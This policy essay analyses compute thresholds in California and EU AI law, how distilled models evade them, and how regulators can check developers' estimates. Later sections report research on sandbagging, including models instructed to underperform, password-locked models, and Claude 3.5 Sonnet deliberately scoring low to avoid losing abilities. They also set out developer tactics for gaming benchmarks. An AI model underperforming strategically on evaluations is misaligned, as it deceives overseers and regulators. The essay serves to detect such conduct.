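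The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 5 June, shows the May wording alongside its replacement. The May version covered a model whose training compute was large enough to create a reasonable expectation of "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". Performance was to be "assessed using benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models.

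This is close to capability-equivalent compute with a recipe frozen at 2024, but it fits distilled models badly. Read literally, the clause requires the expected performance to follow from the quantity of compute. The developer of a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could argue that nobody would expect top performance from that amount alone, and that the teacher accounts for the rest. A court might well have rejected this argument, because reasonable expectations depend on everything known about the training. The February wording did not invite the argument. The drafters were probably thinking of better algorithms. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* also explains the clause this way, saying it would catch models that used clever new technology in place of compute.

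The comparison model was also hypothetical, since no known model had crossed 10²⁶ operations even by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to estimate how such a model would perform, then judge whether its own untrained model would be "similar". It was unclear how close counted as similar. Mowshowitz's guide in Asterisk, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, describes the clause as covering models with similar projected performance, then says that a model trained with less compute is exempt if it doesn't outperform those above the threshold. A model that performed slightly worse than those above the threshold would be covered under the first description and exempt under the second.

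The June amendment deleted the clause and added a cost test. A model now had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing power at market prices. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz objected that the bill would now grow weaker every year, as $100 million bought more computation. With the old clause it would have grown stricter, because it would still have covered models that used better methods to reach the 2024 level with less compute. He cited a rough estimate that 10²⁶ operations already cost only $70 million, which would put the real threshold at about 1.4 × 10²⁶.

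The thresholds under the two versions diverge quickly. Suppose computation becomes 1.35 times cheaper each year, the rate Erben and colleagues use in their Joint Research Centre study, and training methods improve 3-fold a year. By 2026, the cost test would exempt models trained with less than about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the deleted clause would cover models trained with as little as 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

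Opponents of the bill had argued that it would affect academics and small businesses, but Mowshowitz considered that claim untenable once the cost test was in place. The deleted clause would have given small businesses some reason to worry. At 3-fold progress, it would have covered a training run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2027. Such a run costs about $4 million at the rental price assumed earlier for the example student, an amount many start-ups can afford.

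Mowshowitz answered that the bill already had a remedy, the "limited duty exemption". A developer could avoid most duties by certifying that its model was no more capable than an existing one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had an exemption. A start-up repeating what others had safely done two years earlier would have needed little more than a form, signed under penalty of perjury. This defence depended on the exemption, which did not survive. Within weeks the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed eliminating it. With the performance clause still in place, removing the exemption would have left the $4 million developer with the full set of duties.

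Some supporters of the bill also preferred a plain threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can tell in advance whether they will cross it. Benchmarks are easy to game, and a dispute over scores would become a dispute over whether the law applied. A compute threshold also guarantees that the law covers only expensive models, since the price of computation falls more slowly and more predictably than the compute needed for a given ability. However, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could become dangerous and remain outside the law. Anyone keeping the equivalence clause could at least have specified the best performance achievable with 10²⁶ operations and the methods of 2024, which would have settled whose training recipe to assume.

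The clause was too vague, and fixing it would have taken more than a sentence. Mowshowitz had the better argument on coverage if the purpose was to control a given level of ability. If it was to watch the few companies at the frontier, a threshold that covered $4 million training runs would have been a mistake.

The California Legislature's final text kept both the compute figure and the cost test. It let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, but not replace it with a measure of performance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning cost and compute. The legislature had already removed the only part of the definition based on what a model could do. California later adopted a different law, SB 53, which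 went back to using compute. In July 2025, before it passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue test for developers and requiring them to state capability thresholds in their safety protocols. Under this proposal, capability would affect what a covered developer had to disclose, but not whether the law covered it.

### A tenfold discount for distilled models

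Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a way to close the gap without testing each model. They estimated that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and suggested dividing the threshold for distilled models by that factor. The EU's systemic-risk threshold would drop from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP for these models, and the US reporting threshold, which has since lapsed, would have dropped from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

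Much of the evidence for the factor of ten compares the sizes of students and teachers, which doesn't measure savings. Two other lines of evidence compare training at equal performance. In kickstarting, trained programs demonstrate a task to a new one, and in one experiment the new program matched an untaught one in 9.58 times fewer training steps. In reincarnation, a new program builds on another's earlier training. Matching the old program's performance took 10 to 15 times less compute, but the savings fell to between 2 and 5 times when the new program had to surpass it. Both results, however, come from programs that learn by trial and error in settings such as games.

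For language models, Pistillo and Villalobos's one direct comparison shows a saving of 60%, or 2.5-fold, which would lower the thresholds to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 4 × 10²⁵ in the United States. They warn that the experiments behind current estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

Choosing between 2.5 and 10 doesn't solve the problem, because no constant is right for every student. A discount of k treats a student trained with C operations as if it had used k × C. In Barnett's formula, the multiple is instead

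1 + s × (teacher's compute / student's compute)

where s is the reuse share. It depends on how much larger the teacher's budget was. Take a student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by a teacher that used the same amount. Even perfect reuse gives it an adjusted compute of 4 × 10²⁴, well short of the systemic-risk line. The tenfold discount counts it as 2 × 10²⁵ and regulates it. Now take a student trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP by a teacher that used 5 × 10²⁶. At a reuse share of 0.03, its adjusted compute is about 1.6 × 10²⁵, over the line, but the discounted threshold of 10²⁴ misses it. The share would probably be lower with so strong a teacher, so the second mistake is less certain than the first.

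The discount also applies in full to a developer that adds even a small quantity of model-written text to an otherwise ordinary training run. Its threshold would fall by nine tenths, so the law would need to set a minimum amount of such text, and developers would design their training around that minimum. Because most developers now use some synthetic text, a tenfold discount would come close to setting a general threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this manageable, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2024. They added that the number could rise considerably because distillation is cheap; a team of six made Orca, for example.

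Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they think it already captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If the EU adopted both proposals, the threshold for distilled models would return to 10²⁵ FLOP.

A second option, from Pistillo and Villalobos, is to cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. A company then couldn't avoid the rule by training a large model in private and selling only its students. But the rule would also cover a tiny e-mail sorter trained on a frontier model's answers, unless the law added a minimum size or cost, as New York's repealed clause did. The example student would not be covered, because its teacher used only 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher had used 60% more, the student would be covered, even if its abilities were the same.

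### Checking what developers declare

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute and investigate those further. The method needs no confidential information, so officials could use it to spot-check models declared well below the threshold or to find undeclared training runs. But in the same study, they write that nobody can reliably translate capability gains into compute when the gains come from outside models, which seems at first to conflict with their recommendation.

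Their example of the difficulty is Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. After its main training, the developers collected answers to a set of prompts from Tülu and a pool of other models, had a strong model such as GPT-4o grade them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. This stage used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute. The study reports that the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Tülu's own training, the models that wrote the answers and the grader all contributed to those three points. Even with complete records from every company involved, there would be no agreed way to divide the points among these sources and convert each share into FLOP.

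That objection is decisive against any rule meant to measure how much of a teacher's compute went into a student. It doesn't apply to capability-equivalent compute itself, which estimates the compute needed to match the student from scratch and doesn't require working out the teacher's share. But it does mean that an estimate far above a model's declared compute can't prove the developer under-reported, because the developer may instead have had a good teacher or better methods than the reference recipe.

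DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student would fail almost any check of this kind, because its science equivalent was around 25 times the compute used to train its starting weights. Yet DeepSeek had disclosed that the model was distilled. The example student, with a ratio of 2.8, would pass if officials investigated only ratios above 4.2, the error factor calculated earlier.

The same margin also allows substantial under-reporting. An undistilled model of the student's size and training data has an equivalent of about 0.9 times its real compute, so its developer could conceal nearly four fifths of that compute before the ratio passed 4.2. A performance check is therefore useful for finding gross under-reporting and deciding which records to request first. For the later steps, Erben and colleagues suggest other evidence, including separate estimates from hardware use and model size, data from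 cloud companies, and protected reports from employees. This evidence can show whether a high ratio comes from a concealed training run or a good teacher.

### Designation by capability in the EU

The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk without a compute count or an estimate of equivalent compute. A model can qualify, whatever its training compute, if it has "high-impact capabilities" or an equivalent impact. Article 3 defines such capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can consider benchmarks and how widely people use the model.

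Erben and colleagues rely on this route to answer critics who say that small models increasingly outperform large ones. They argue that regulators can designate a dangerous small model individually instead of lowering the compute threshold to reach it. Regulators can then keep the threshold focused on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Designation depends on how a model compares with the most advanced models, which improve every year, so a model can qualify in one year and be far behind two years later. An equivalent measured against Llama 3.1 doesn't change, because its recipe is frozen. DeepSeek's small student would still be above 10²⁵ FLOP in science on that curve, but nobody in December 2026 would rank it with the leading models. For designation, officials would do better to compare a model directly with a current leader, as the Joint Research Centre's benchmark proposal does with its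 cut-off.

The drawback of designation is that the Commission has to notice a model, test it and defend its decision, whereas a presumption leaves it to the developer to come forward. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on the sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Most are harmless, but officials would need a way to choose which to examine. They could use compute equivalents estimated from published scores. An error of a factor of four would matter little, because officials would then examine the chosen models directly.

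### Whether the conversion is needed

A regulator who has measured a student's ability can regulate on the measurement. Converting it to FLOP adds the errors of the reference curve and tells the regulator nothing new about what the student can do. The objection has a simple mathematical form. If f(C) is the performance that the reference recipe reaches with compute C, and f always rises, then

equivalent compute > T exactly when score > f(T)

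so every threshold in equivalent FLOP is a pass mark on a test in other units. On the Llama 2 line for GSM8K, 10²³ FLOP corresponds to a score of about 19%. "An equivalent above 10²³ FLOP" and "a score above 19%" cover the same models, and the second is easier to understand and to apply.

One reply is that FLOP give all models a common scale, which is of some help when tests change. Benchmarks saturate, so a law that set a pass mark on a particular test would need amending every few years. A law that names a level of compute and a reference recipe can stay the same while officials replace the test and run the reference models on the new one to find the new pass mark. But models would not share a single scale if the law counted actual compute for ordinary models and equivalent compute for distilled ones. Two models with identical scores could then fall on different sides of the threshold because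 one was distilled.

Continuity with existing law is a better reason. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany have already agreed on figures in FLOP, and negotiating a level of capability from scratch would be slow. The AI Act lets the Commission supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks, and the Commission could use the reference curve to choose the pass marks in a principled way. But this requires converting the threshold once rather than converting every model. Both procedures give the same answer in theory, but converting the threshold is much easier to administer. The Commission would settle the curve in public before anyone knew which models it would affect. If officials converted each distilled model's score separately, every developer near the threshold would have a reason to reopen the choice of recipe and constants.

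The conversion is most useful when nobody outside the company knows which model was the teacher, because officials can calculate an equivalent from the student's scores alone. In 2026, US authorities accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. An official who wanted to count the teacher's contribution in such a case would need to know which model the developer had queried, how often, and how much compute was used to train it. The developer would have no reason to say, and the teacher's owner might not want to disclose its own figures. A discount would fail as well, because it applies only to a model that officials can prove was distilled.

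A gap between a model's scores and its declared compute would not prove the accusation, since an efficient developer with no teacher could produce the same gap. An official can also apply a pass mark without knowing the teacher, so even here the conversion is necessary only for comparing the student with a declared or suspected amount of compute. Equivalence therefore has a limited role: it can translate an existing threshold into test scores and help decide which developers' figures to question, but the scores alone are enough to decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

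### Before training begins

Compute thresholds can apply before a model exists, but a compute equivalent based on measured performance is available only once there is a student model to test. Erben and colleagues think that developers usually know whether a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP one to three weeks before the final training run, once they have committed the hardware. The AI Act gives them two weeks from that point to notify the Commission. Several of the duties in SB 1047 also began before training, so its drafters asked what performance a developer could "reasonably" expect, which in effect required a forecast.

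Forecasts for distilled students are still too rough to decide a close case. For the example student, the Apple team's scaling law gives a forecast equivalent of about 5 × 10²² FLOP, while the loss assumed for the finished model gives 2.7 × 10²³. The EU's lower threshold lies between the two, so relying on the forecast would exempt the model. Its developer could get a better forecast by training a few much smaller students with the same teacher and extrapolating from their results. Companies often already run such experiments two to six weeks before a large training run, according to Erben and colleagues.

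The delay matters little for small students. The example student would finish training in just over two days on 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed, so a rule could let the developer train it and require tests before release. For the largest models, distilled or not, the ordinary compute count already gives advance notice.

The difficult cases lie between these. Training a student with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's systemic-risk threshold, would take about two months on 2,000 chips. If learning from a teacher made the student as capable as a model trained from scratch with twice that compute, its equivalent would reach the threshold. A forecast is useful here even if it is wrong by a factor of two or three, because the Commission could use it to ask for early notice and better security for the model's parameters, and wait until the tests are done to classify the model.

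Erben and colleagues mention that a regulator can discourage dishonest forecasts by asking developers to predict their models' test results in advance and imposing additional requirements on those who predict badly. For a distilled model, the developer would file its expected scores along with the planned compute and the teacher's identity, and the regulator would compare those scores with the finished student's results. If a developer repeatedly forecast a score just under the pass mark and then exceeded the mark, the regulator would no longer trust its forecast for the next model.

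## Contesting or manipulating an estimate

When a model outperforms its developer's forecast, the developer may have misjudged the training run or deliberately filed a low figure. Officials are similarly unsure of a developer's honesty when it objects to a compute equivalent. In an honest dispute, both sides can inspect the evidence and disagree about what it means. Manipulation changes the evidence itself, so the official is no longer measuring what the model can do. One practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer will let someone else repeat the measurement.

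### Objections a developer can fairly make

| Objection | Likely error in the estimate | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are unlike the model's use | Too high or too low, depending on the subject | Scores on a sample of real tasks, for the student and the reference models |
| The training data contained test material | Too high | Scores on new questions of the same difficulty |
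| The reference recipe is out of date | Too high | From-scratch models trained by a newer recipe |
| The curve extends beyond its data | Unknown direction | A reference run close to the estimated compute |
| The student used more computation per answer than the reference models | Too high (too low if it used less) | Repeated tests at equal budgets |

The example student's general figure, 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, averages its results on exam questions, programming and school mathematics. If the developer sells the model as an office assistant and persuades the official to drop mathematics, the figure falls to 1.7 × 10²³. If the developer sells it as a mathematics tutor, the same reasoning would count only mathematics and raise the figure to 7.2 × 10²³, but no developer would volunteer that argument. The case for dropping a subject is weak for any general-purpose model, because buyers can put the model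 to uses its developer never advertised.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is easier to check. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured it for GSM8K, the test on which the example student does best. The researchers had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty, then tested a range of models on both sets. The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed almost no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

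An 8-point correction would take the student from 55% to 47% on GSM8K. Its mathematics equivalent would fall from 7.2 × 10²³ to 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and its general equivalent from 2.7 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. These changes are small, and they may be in the wrong direction. If the Llama 2 reference models also saw test questions, their published scores are too high, and correcting only the student's score would make its equivalent too low. The developer should therefore have to show the reference models' drops alongside the student's.

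A developer's objection that the recipe is out of date is fair if the rule requires a current one. But if legislators froze the recipe to hold the level of ability constant, the developer is objecting to the law, and the official has no error to correct.

A developer can reasonably object that the student's loss-based estimate extrapolates the curve too far, but this doesn't apply to the benchmark estimates, which needed no extrapolation. If the objection succeeds, it widens the interval without moving its centre.

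Unequal computation during testing can affect an estimate more than contamination does. If the student reached 55% on GSM8K only by making ten attempts per problem, and scores 40% with one attempt, which is what the reference models were allowed, its compute equivalent for mathematics halves to about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A single rerun with one attempt per problem would resolve the dispute within a day or so and requires no confidential information.

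Developers will normally raise only the objections that help them. Four accepted corrections by a factor of 1.5 each would divide the student's estimate by about five, to 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, well below the general-purpose threshold. An official hearing such a case should look just as hard for corrections that raise the figure, such as one for a token limit that cut off the student's answers.

### The EU's rebuttal procedure

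The EU's procedure for contesting the presumption of systemic risk is the best existing model for handling these disputes. A presumption based on equivalent compute could follow the same steps.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets the threshold or will meet it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the notification should state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The provider submits any rebuttal with the notification. Because providers should estimate compute before the main training run starts, the rebuttal may concern a model that doesn't exist yet. The Commission therefore accepts both measured benchmark results and forecasts, such as those from scaling analyses. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, including the architecture,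 the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model is expected to use.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its most direct argument is that the model won't match the most advanced models. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model is at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP presumably has an easier case than one whose model is at 5 × 10²⁵. Safeguards are not a ground for exemption because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must keep assessing.

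The Commission itself decides whether to accept a rebuttal. Before rejecting one, it must send the provider a draft decision, let the provider respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must state reasons. The provider's duties apply throughout this process, so it can't gain time by filing weak arguments. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave proves incomplete, incorrect or misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

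A successful rebuttal doesn't protect a model from later designation based on its capabilities or impact. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model can request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

A provider could raise most of the fair objections in this procedure. The Commission asks for test results and training details, so a provider could submit scores on fresh questions or at equal budgets. The age of the recipe would hardly matter, because the model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification. DeepSeek could rebut a presumption about its 8-billion-parameter student today by showing how far the student trails the current leaders, whatever its compute equivalent on an old curve. But a provider that objects to extrapolation would have trouble relying on its own scaling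 forecast.

The 10²³ FLOP threshold has no comparable procedure. The guidelines say only that, as an exception, a model above this threshold is not general-purpose if it lacks generality. Their example is a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The example student's developer could point out that its training text was mostly mathematics, but would find it hard to present the student as a comparable specialist when it scores 50% on exam questions from 57 subjects.

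No decision on a systemic-risk rebuttal appears to have become public by early December 2026, although enforcement has begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, so some disagreements over classification may end there without becoming public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the only public sign of a successful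 rebuttal might be that the model is not on the list.

### Ways to push an estimate down

In their benchmark proposal, Hobbhahn and colleagues expect two kinds of manipulation. A developer might train a model to do worse, either on all tests or on the one that would lower the overall score most. It might also test the model badly without changing it, which they call under-elicitation. They consider under-elicitation unlikely on question sets, where they specify the procedure in detail, and easier on longer tasks, where results depend on the tools around the model.

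Deliberately weakening a model in one subject has a limited effect on its general figure if the assessor averages equivalents on a logarithmic scale. If the example student's mathematics equivalent fell tenfold, its general figure would fall only to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, still above the EU's general-purpose threshold. A developer could lower the figure further by splitting the model, for example into three specialists that each keep the student's ability in one subject and drop to an equivalent of 3 × 10²² FLOP in the other two.

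| Model | General knowledge | Programming | Mathematics | Average (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Knowledge specialist | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² | 3 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Programming specialist | 3 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Mathematics specialist | 3 × 10²² | 3 × 10²² | 7.2 × 10²³ | 8.7 × 10²² |

All three specialists fall below 10²³, although a customer who buys all of them gets everything the original could do. The obvious remedy is to treat models that a developer offers together as a single model, using the best score in each subject. The Commission's guidelines partly do this already by treating everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, which would cover specialists fine-tuned from a common base. It is less clear whether they cover specialists that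 the developer pre-trained separately with the same teacher.

Some companies do get more from their compute than others, so a developer's claim to have a better, unpublished training recipe is hard to dismiss and even harder to check. For the example student, a claimed threefold advantage would lower its capability-equivalent compute to 9 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold. Officials can reasonably refuse to consider a recipe until the developer has shown them models trained from scratch with it. The developer must then either reveal a trade secret or accept the public curve.

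### How far scores have been moved in practice

Selective reporting raises scores without changing the models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

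Chance alone gives the best of many versions an advantage. If 27 equally good models have random errors with the same standard deviation, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. The example student's score of 20% on HumanEval has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the best of 27 such students might score 26%, which would double its programming equivalent to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The real effect would be somewhat smaller because the versions would answer the same 164 problems and so share part of the error.

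Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is also easy to produce in the laboratory. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while answering ordinary questions normally, and both largely complied. They also fine-tuned smaller models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Some models could aim for a particular score, which would be useful to a developer trying to finish just below a pass mark.

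A model may also underperform when nobody has asked it to. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models a multiplication test and documentation they could read first. In one version, the documentation said that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's mathematical abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when the documentation gave it a reason to do well and 34% when it gave it a reason to do badly. The setting was artificial and the hint was strong, so the result doesn't show how often models behave this way in ordinary testing. But an honest developer could still submit a score that is far too low, so an official who finds hidden ability shouldn't assume fraud.

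### The commercial wish for high scores

Developers usually want their models to look good. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider this a natural protection against deliberately low scores, because the benchmarks a regulator would use also appear in marketing, where a low score suggests a poor product.

This protection is strong for the example student. To lower its general figure to 10²³ FLOP evenly across the three subjects, the developer would have to report about 40% on MMLU instead of 50%, 14% on HumanEval instead of 20%, and 34% on GSM8K instead of 55%. The student's reported MMLU score would then be lower than the smallest Llama 2's. Few companies would advertise such scores to avoid the documentation duties of a general-purpose model, though more might do so to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties.

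Reputation won't deter a developer from understating a model's scores to the regulator if it can show customers different ones. Officials should therefore compare the scores a company files with those it publishes, and ask it to explain any gap. Reputation is also a weak deterrent for a company that uses a model only internally or sells it to a few clients who run their own tests.

The reference models' developers also want high scores. If they published inflated results, the curve will overstate the ability gained from each amount of compute, and the compute estimate for every student measured against it will be too low.

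### What a reviewer can do

Hidden test questions guard against both memorisation and targeted underperformance, because a developer can't train for or against questions it has never seen. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using hidden tests for this purpose and changing the benchmarks every six months. They also want public tests so that providers can assess themselves. These two aims conflict, and a sensible compromise is to use public tests for self-assessment and hidden ones for spot checks.

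The hidden set must be large enough to reveal a gap. If a score on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test problems is compared with a score on 1,200 hidden ones, a difference of less than about 4 points could be chance. A difference of that size changes the student's mathematics equivalent by a factor of only 1.2. With two programming tests of 164 problems each, a difference of nearly 9 points could be chance. A reported score of almost 29% for a student whose true score is 20% could therefore go undetected, and it would nearly triple the student's programming equivalent.

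A new private test has no past results, so someone has to run the reference models on it before it can be used to estimate a model's compute equivalent. If the developer hosts the model and can read the questions, the test may also stay private for only one use. The reviewer can avoid this by running the model on independent hardware, but then needs a copy of the model's parameters and has to protect them.

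In independent elicitation, the reviewer rather than the developer tries to get the best performance from the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods the provider says it used, the regulator's results should take precedence. The European Commission can request access to a model for this purpose, and can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office has held a workshop on who is qualified to do this work (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and has sought advice on evaluators embedded with providers (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

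Access alone may not be enough. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these were decisions. A company can limit elicitation by stopping early, which outsiders may not notice. Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. An equivalence report could similarly record every setting tried and the reason for stopping.

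Fine-tuning is the strongest form of elicitation tested so far. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored those abilities in full without the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of them designed to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well. A rise in score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the earlier score was deliberately low. This matters less for estimating a compute equivalent than for accusing a developer of sandbagging,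 provided the reviewer fine-tunes the reference models in the same way and fits the curve to their improved scores.

Reviewers should also test the version that customers actually get. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the site tested it, TechCrunch reported. A developer trying to stay below a threshold could do the reverse and submit a weaker version than the one it releases. Reviewers can check for this cheaply by buying access through an ordinary customer account. They have to repeat the check after each update, since developers can change a hosted model at any time.

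Fixing the reference recipe in advance prevents either side from choosing a curve after seeing the scores, but it also leaves any error in the published curve in force until the next scheduled revision. The rule should therefore let anyone object to the curve at fixed dates, but not during disputes about individual models.

### Itemized accounts of teacher use

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier propose that developers file an itemized report that auditors can check, as companies do with their finances. The report would list the compute and money spent on each activity and justify every estimate and exemption. Developers would count training a teacher model, generating and selecting data, and abandoned versions of the model. They could exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as they can show that it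 didn't also improve capability.

They would also exempt open resources that a developer obtains free from others. To prevent abuse, they suggest that a regulator might still count anything the same developer released openly within, say, six months before starting work on the new model. If the example student's developer trained the teacher itself and kept it private, the total is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer published the teacher seven months before starting on the student, the teacher's training is excluded and the total falls to about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Waiting seven months after publication instead of six can therefore reduce the count almost eighteenfold without changing the student's abilities.

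For a distilled model, the useful items would be the teacher's name and version, how many tokens it produced, how many of those the developer kept, whether the student saw the teacher's probabilities or only its text, and the price paid. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who queries someone else's model may not know how much compute was used, but does know exactly what it paid. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute partly for this reason.

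These items don't change the equivalent, but they help the reviewer interpret it. Knowing which teacher was used can explain a large gap between equivalent and declared compute, and the reviewer can check a record of the prompts for test questions.

The EU's experience with public summaries of training content suggests that such accounts would need enforcement. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI accountability research group AIAL, graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found. Most earned about a C for transparency and slightly less for usefulness. The summaries were often ambiguous about synthetic data, even though the official template has fields for it, and only one Chinese provider appeared to have published one. A confidential filing to an office that can impose fines might be more complete than these public summaries, but the office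 would still need invoices and system logs to verify it.

### Whether plain compute counts are harder to game

A false compute count is harder to sustain than a false benchmark score. A developer can lower a benchmark score with one hidden instruction to the model, but large training runs leave traces in chip purchases, cloud records and the memories of many employees. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report two independent estimates, one from hardware use and one from the model's size and data, because a falsified figure would have to fit both. They also argue that using less compute limits what a model can do, so a developer can't get under the threshold without giving up some capability.

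But developers can often reduce a count legally instead of falsifying it. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. The EU's exclusions, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), include failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models and publicly available synthetic data. If the example student's developer published the text the teacher model generated, the count for systemic risk could fall from 3.8 × 10²³ to 9.6 × 10²² FLOP.

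Another gap is that a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 800,000 examples, and the resulting student beat much larger models at mathematics. If the examples were 10,000 tokens each and DeepSeek made two passes over them, the fine-tuning would have taken less than 10²¹ FLOP, about a thousandth of Llama's training compute.

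Narrow counts are misleading even when no threshold applies. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, which V3 had learned from. R1 was built from V3's base model, so a full count would have to include R1's training without counting the shared pre-training twice.

Plain counts are therefore difficult to falsify but easy to avoid. Equivalents are easier to falsify, but developers would have difficulty avoiding them by rearranging the training. Comparing the two can reveal distillation, which produces a small count and a high equivalent, and sandbagging by an ordinary model, which produces a large count and a low equivalent. Undistilled models of the example student's kind have an equivalent of about 0.9 times their real compute, so with an error factor of 4.2, a ratio of equivalent to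 real compute below about 0.2 would justify retesting the model with stronger elicitation.

A distilled student can underperform by more than a model trained without a teacher before its estimate looks suspicious. If the example student underperformed until its equivalent fell to its own training compute of 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the student would look like a model trained without a teacher. Only the account of teacher use would give a reviewer reason to doubt the result, and the developer could answer, perhaps truthfully, that the teacher had made little difference after 250 training tokens per parameter.
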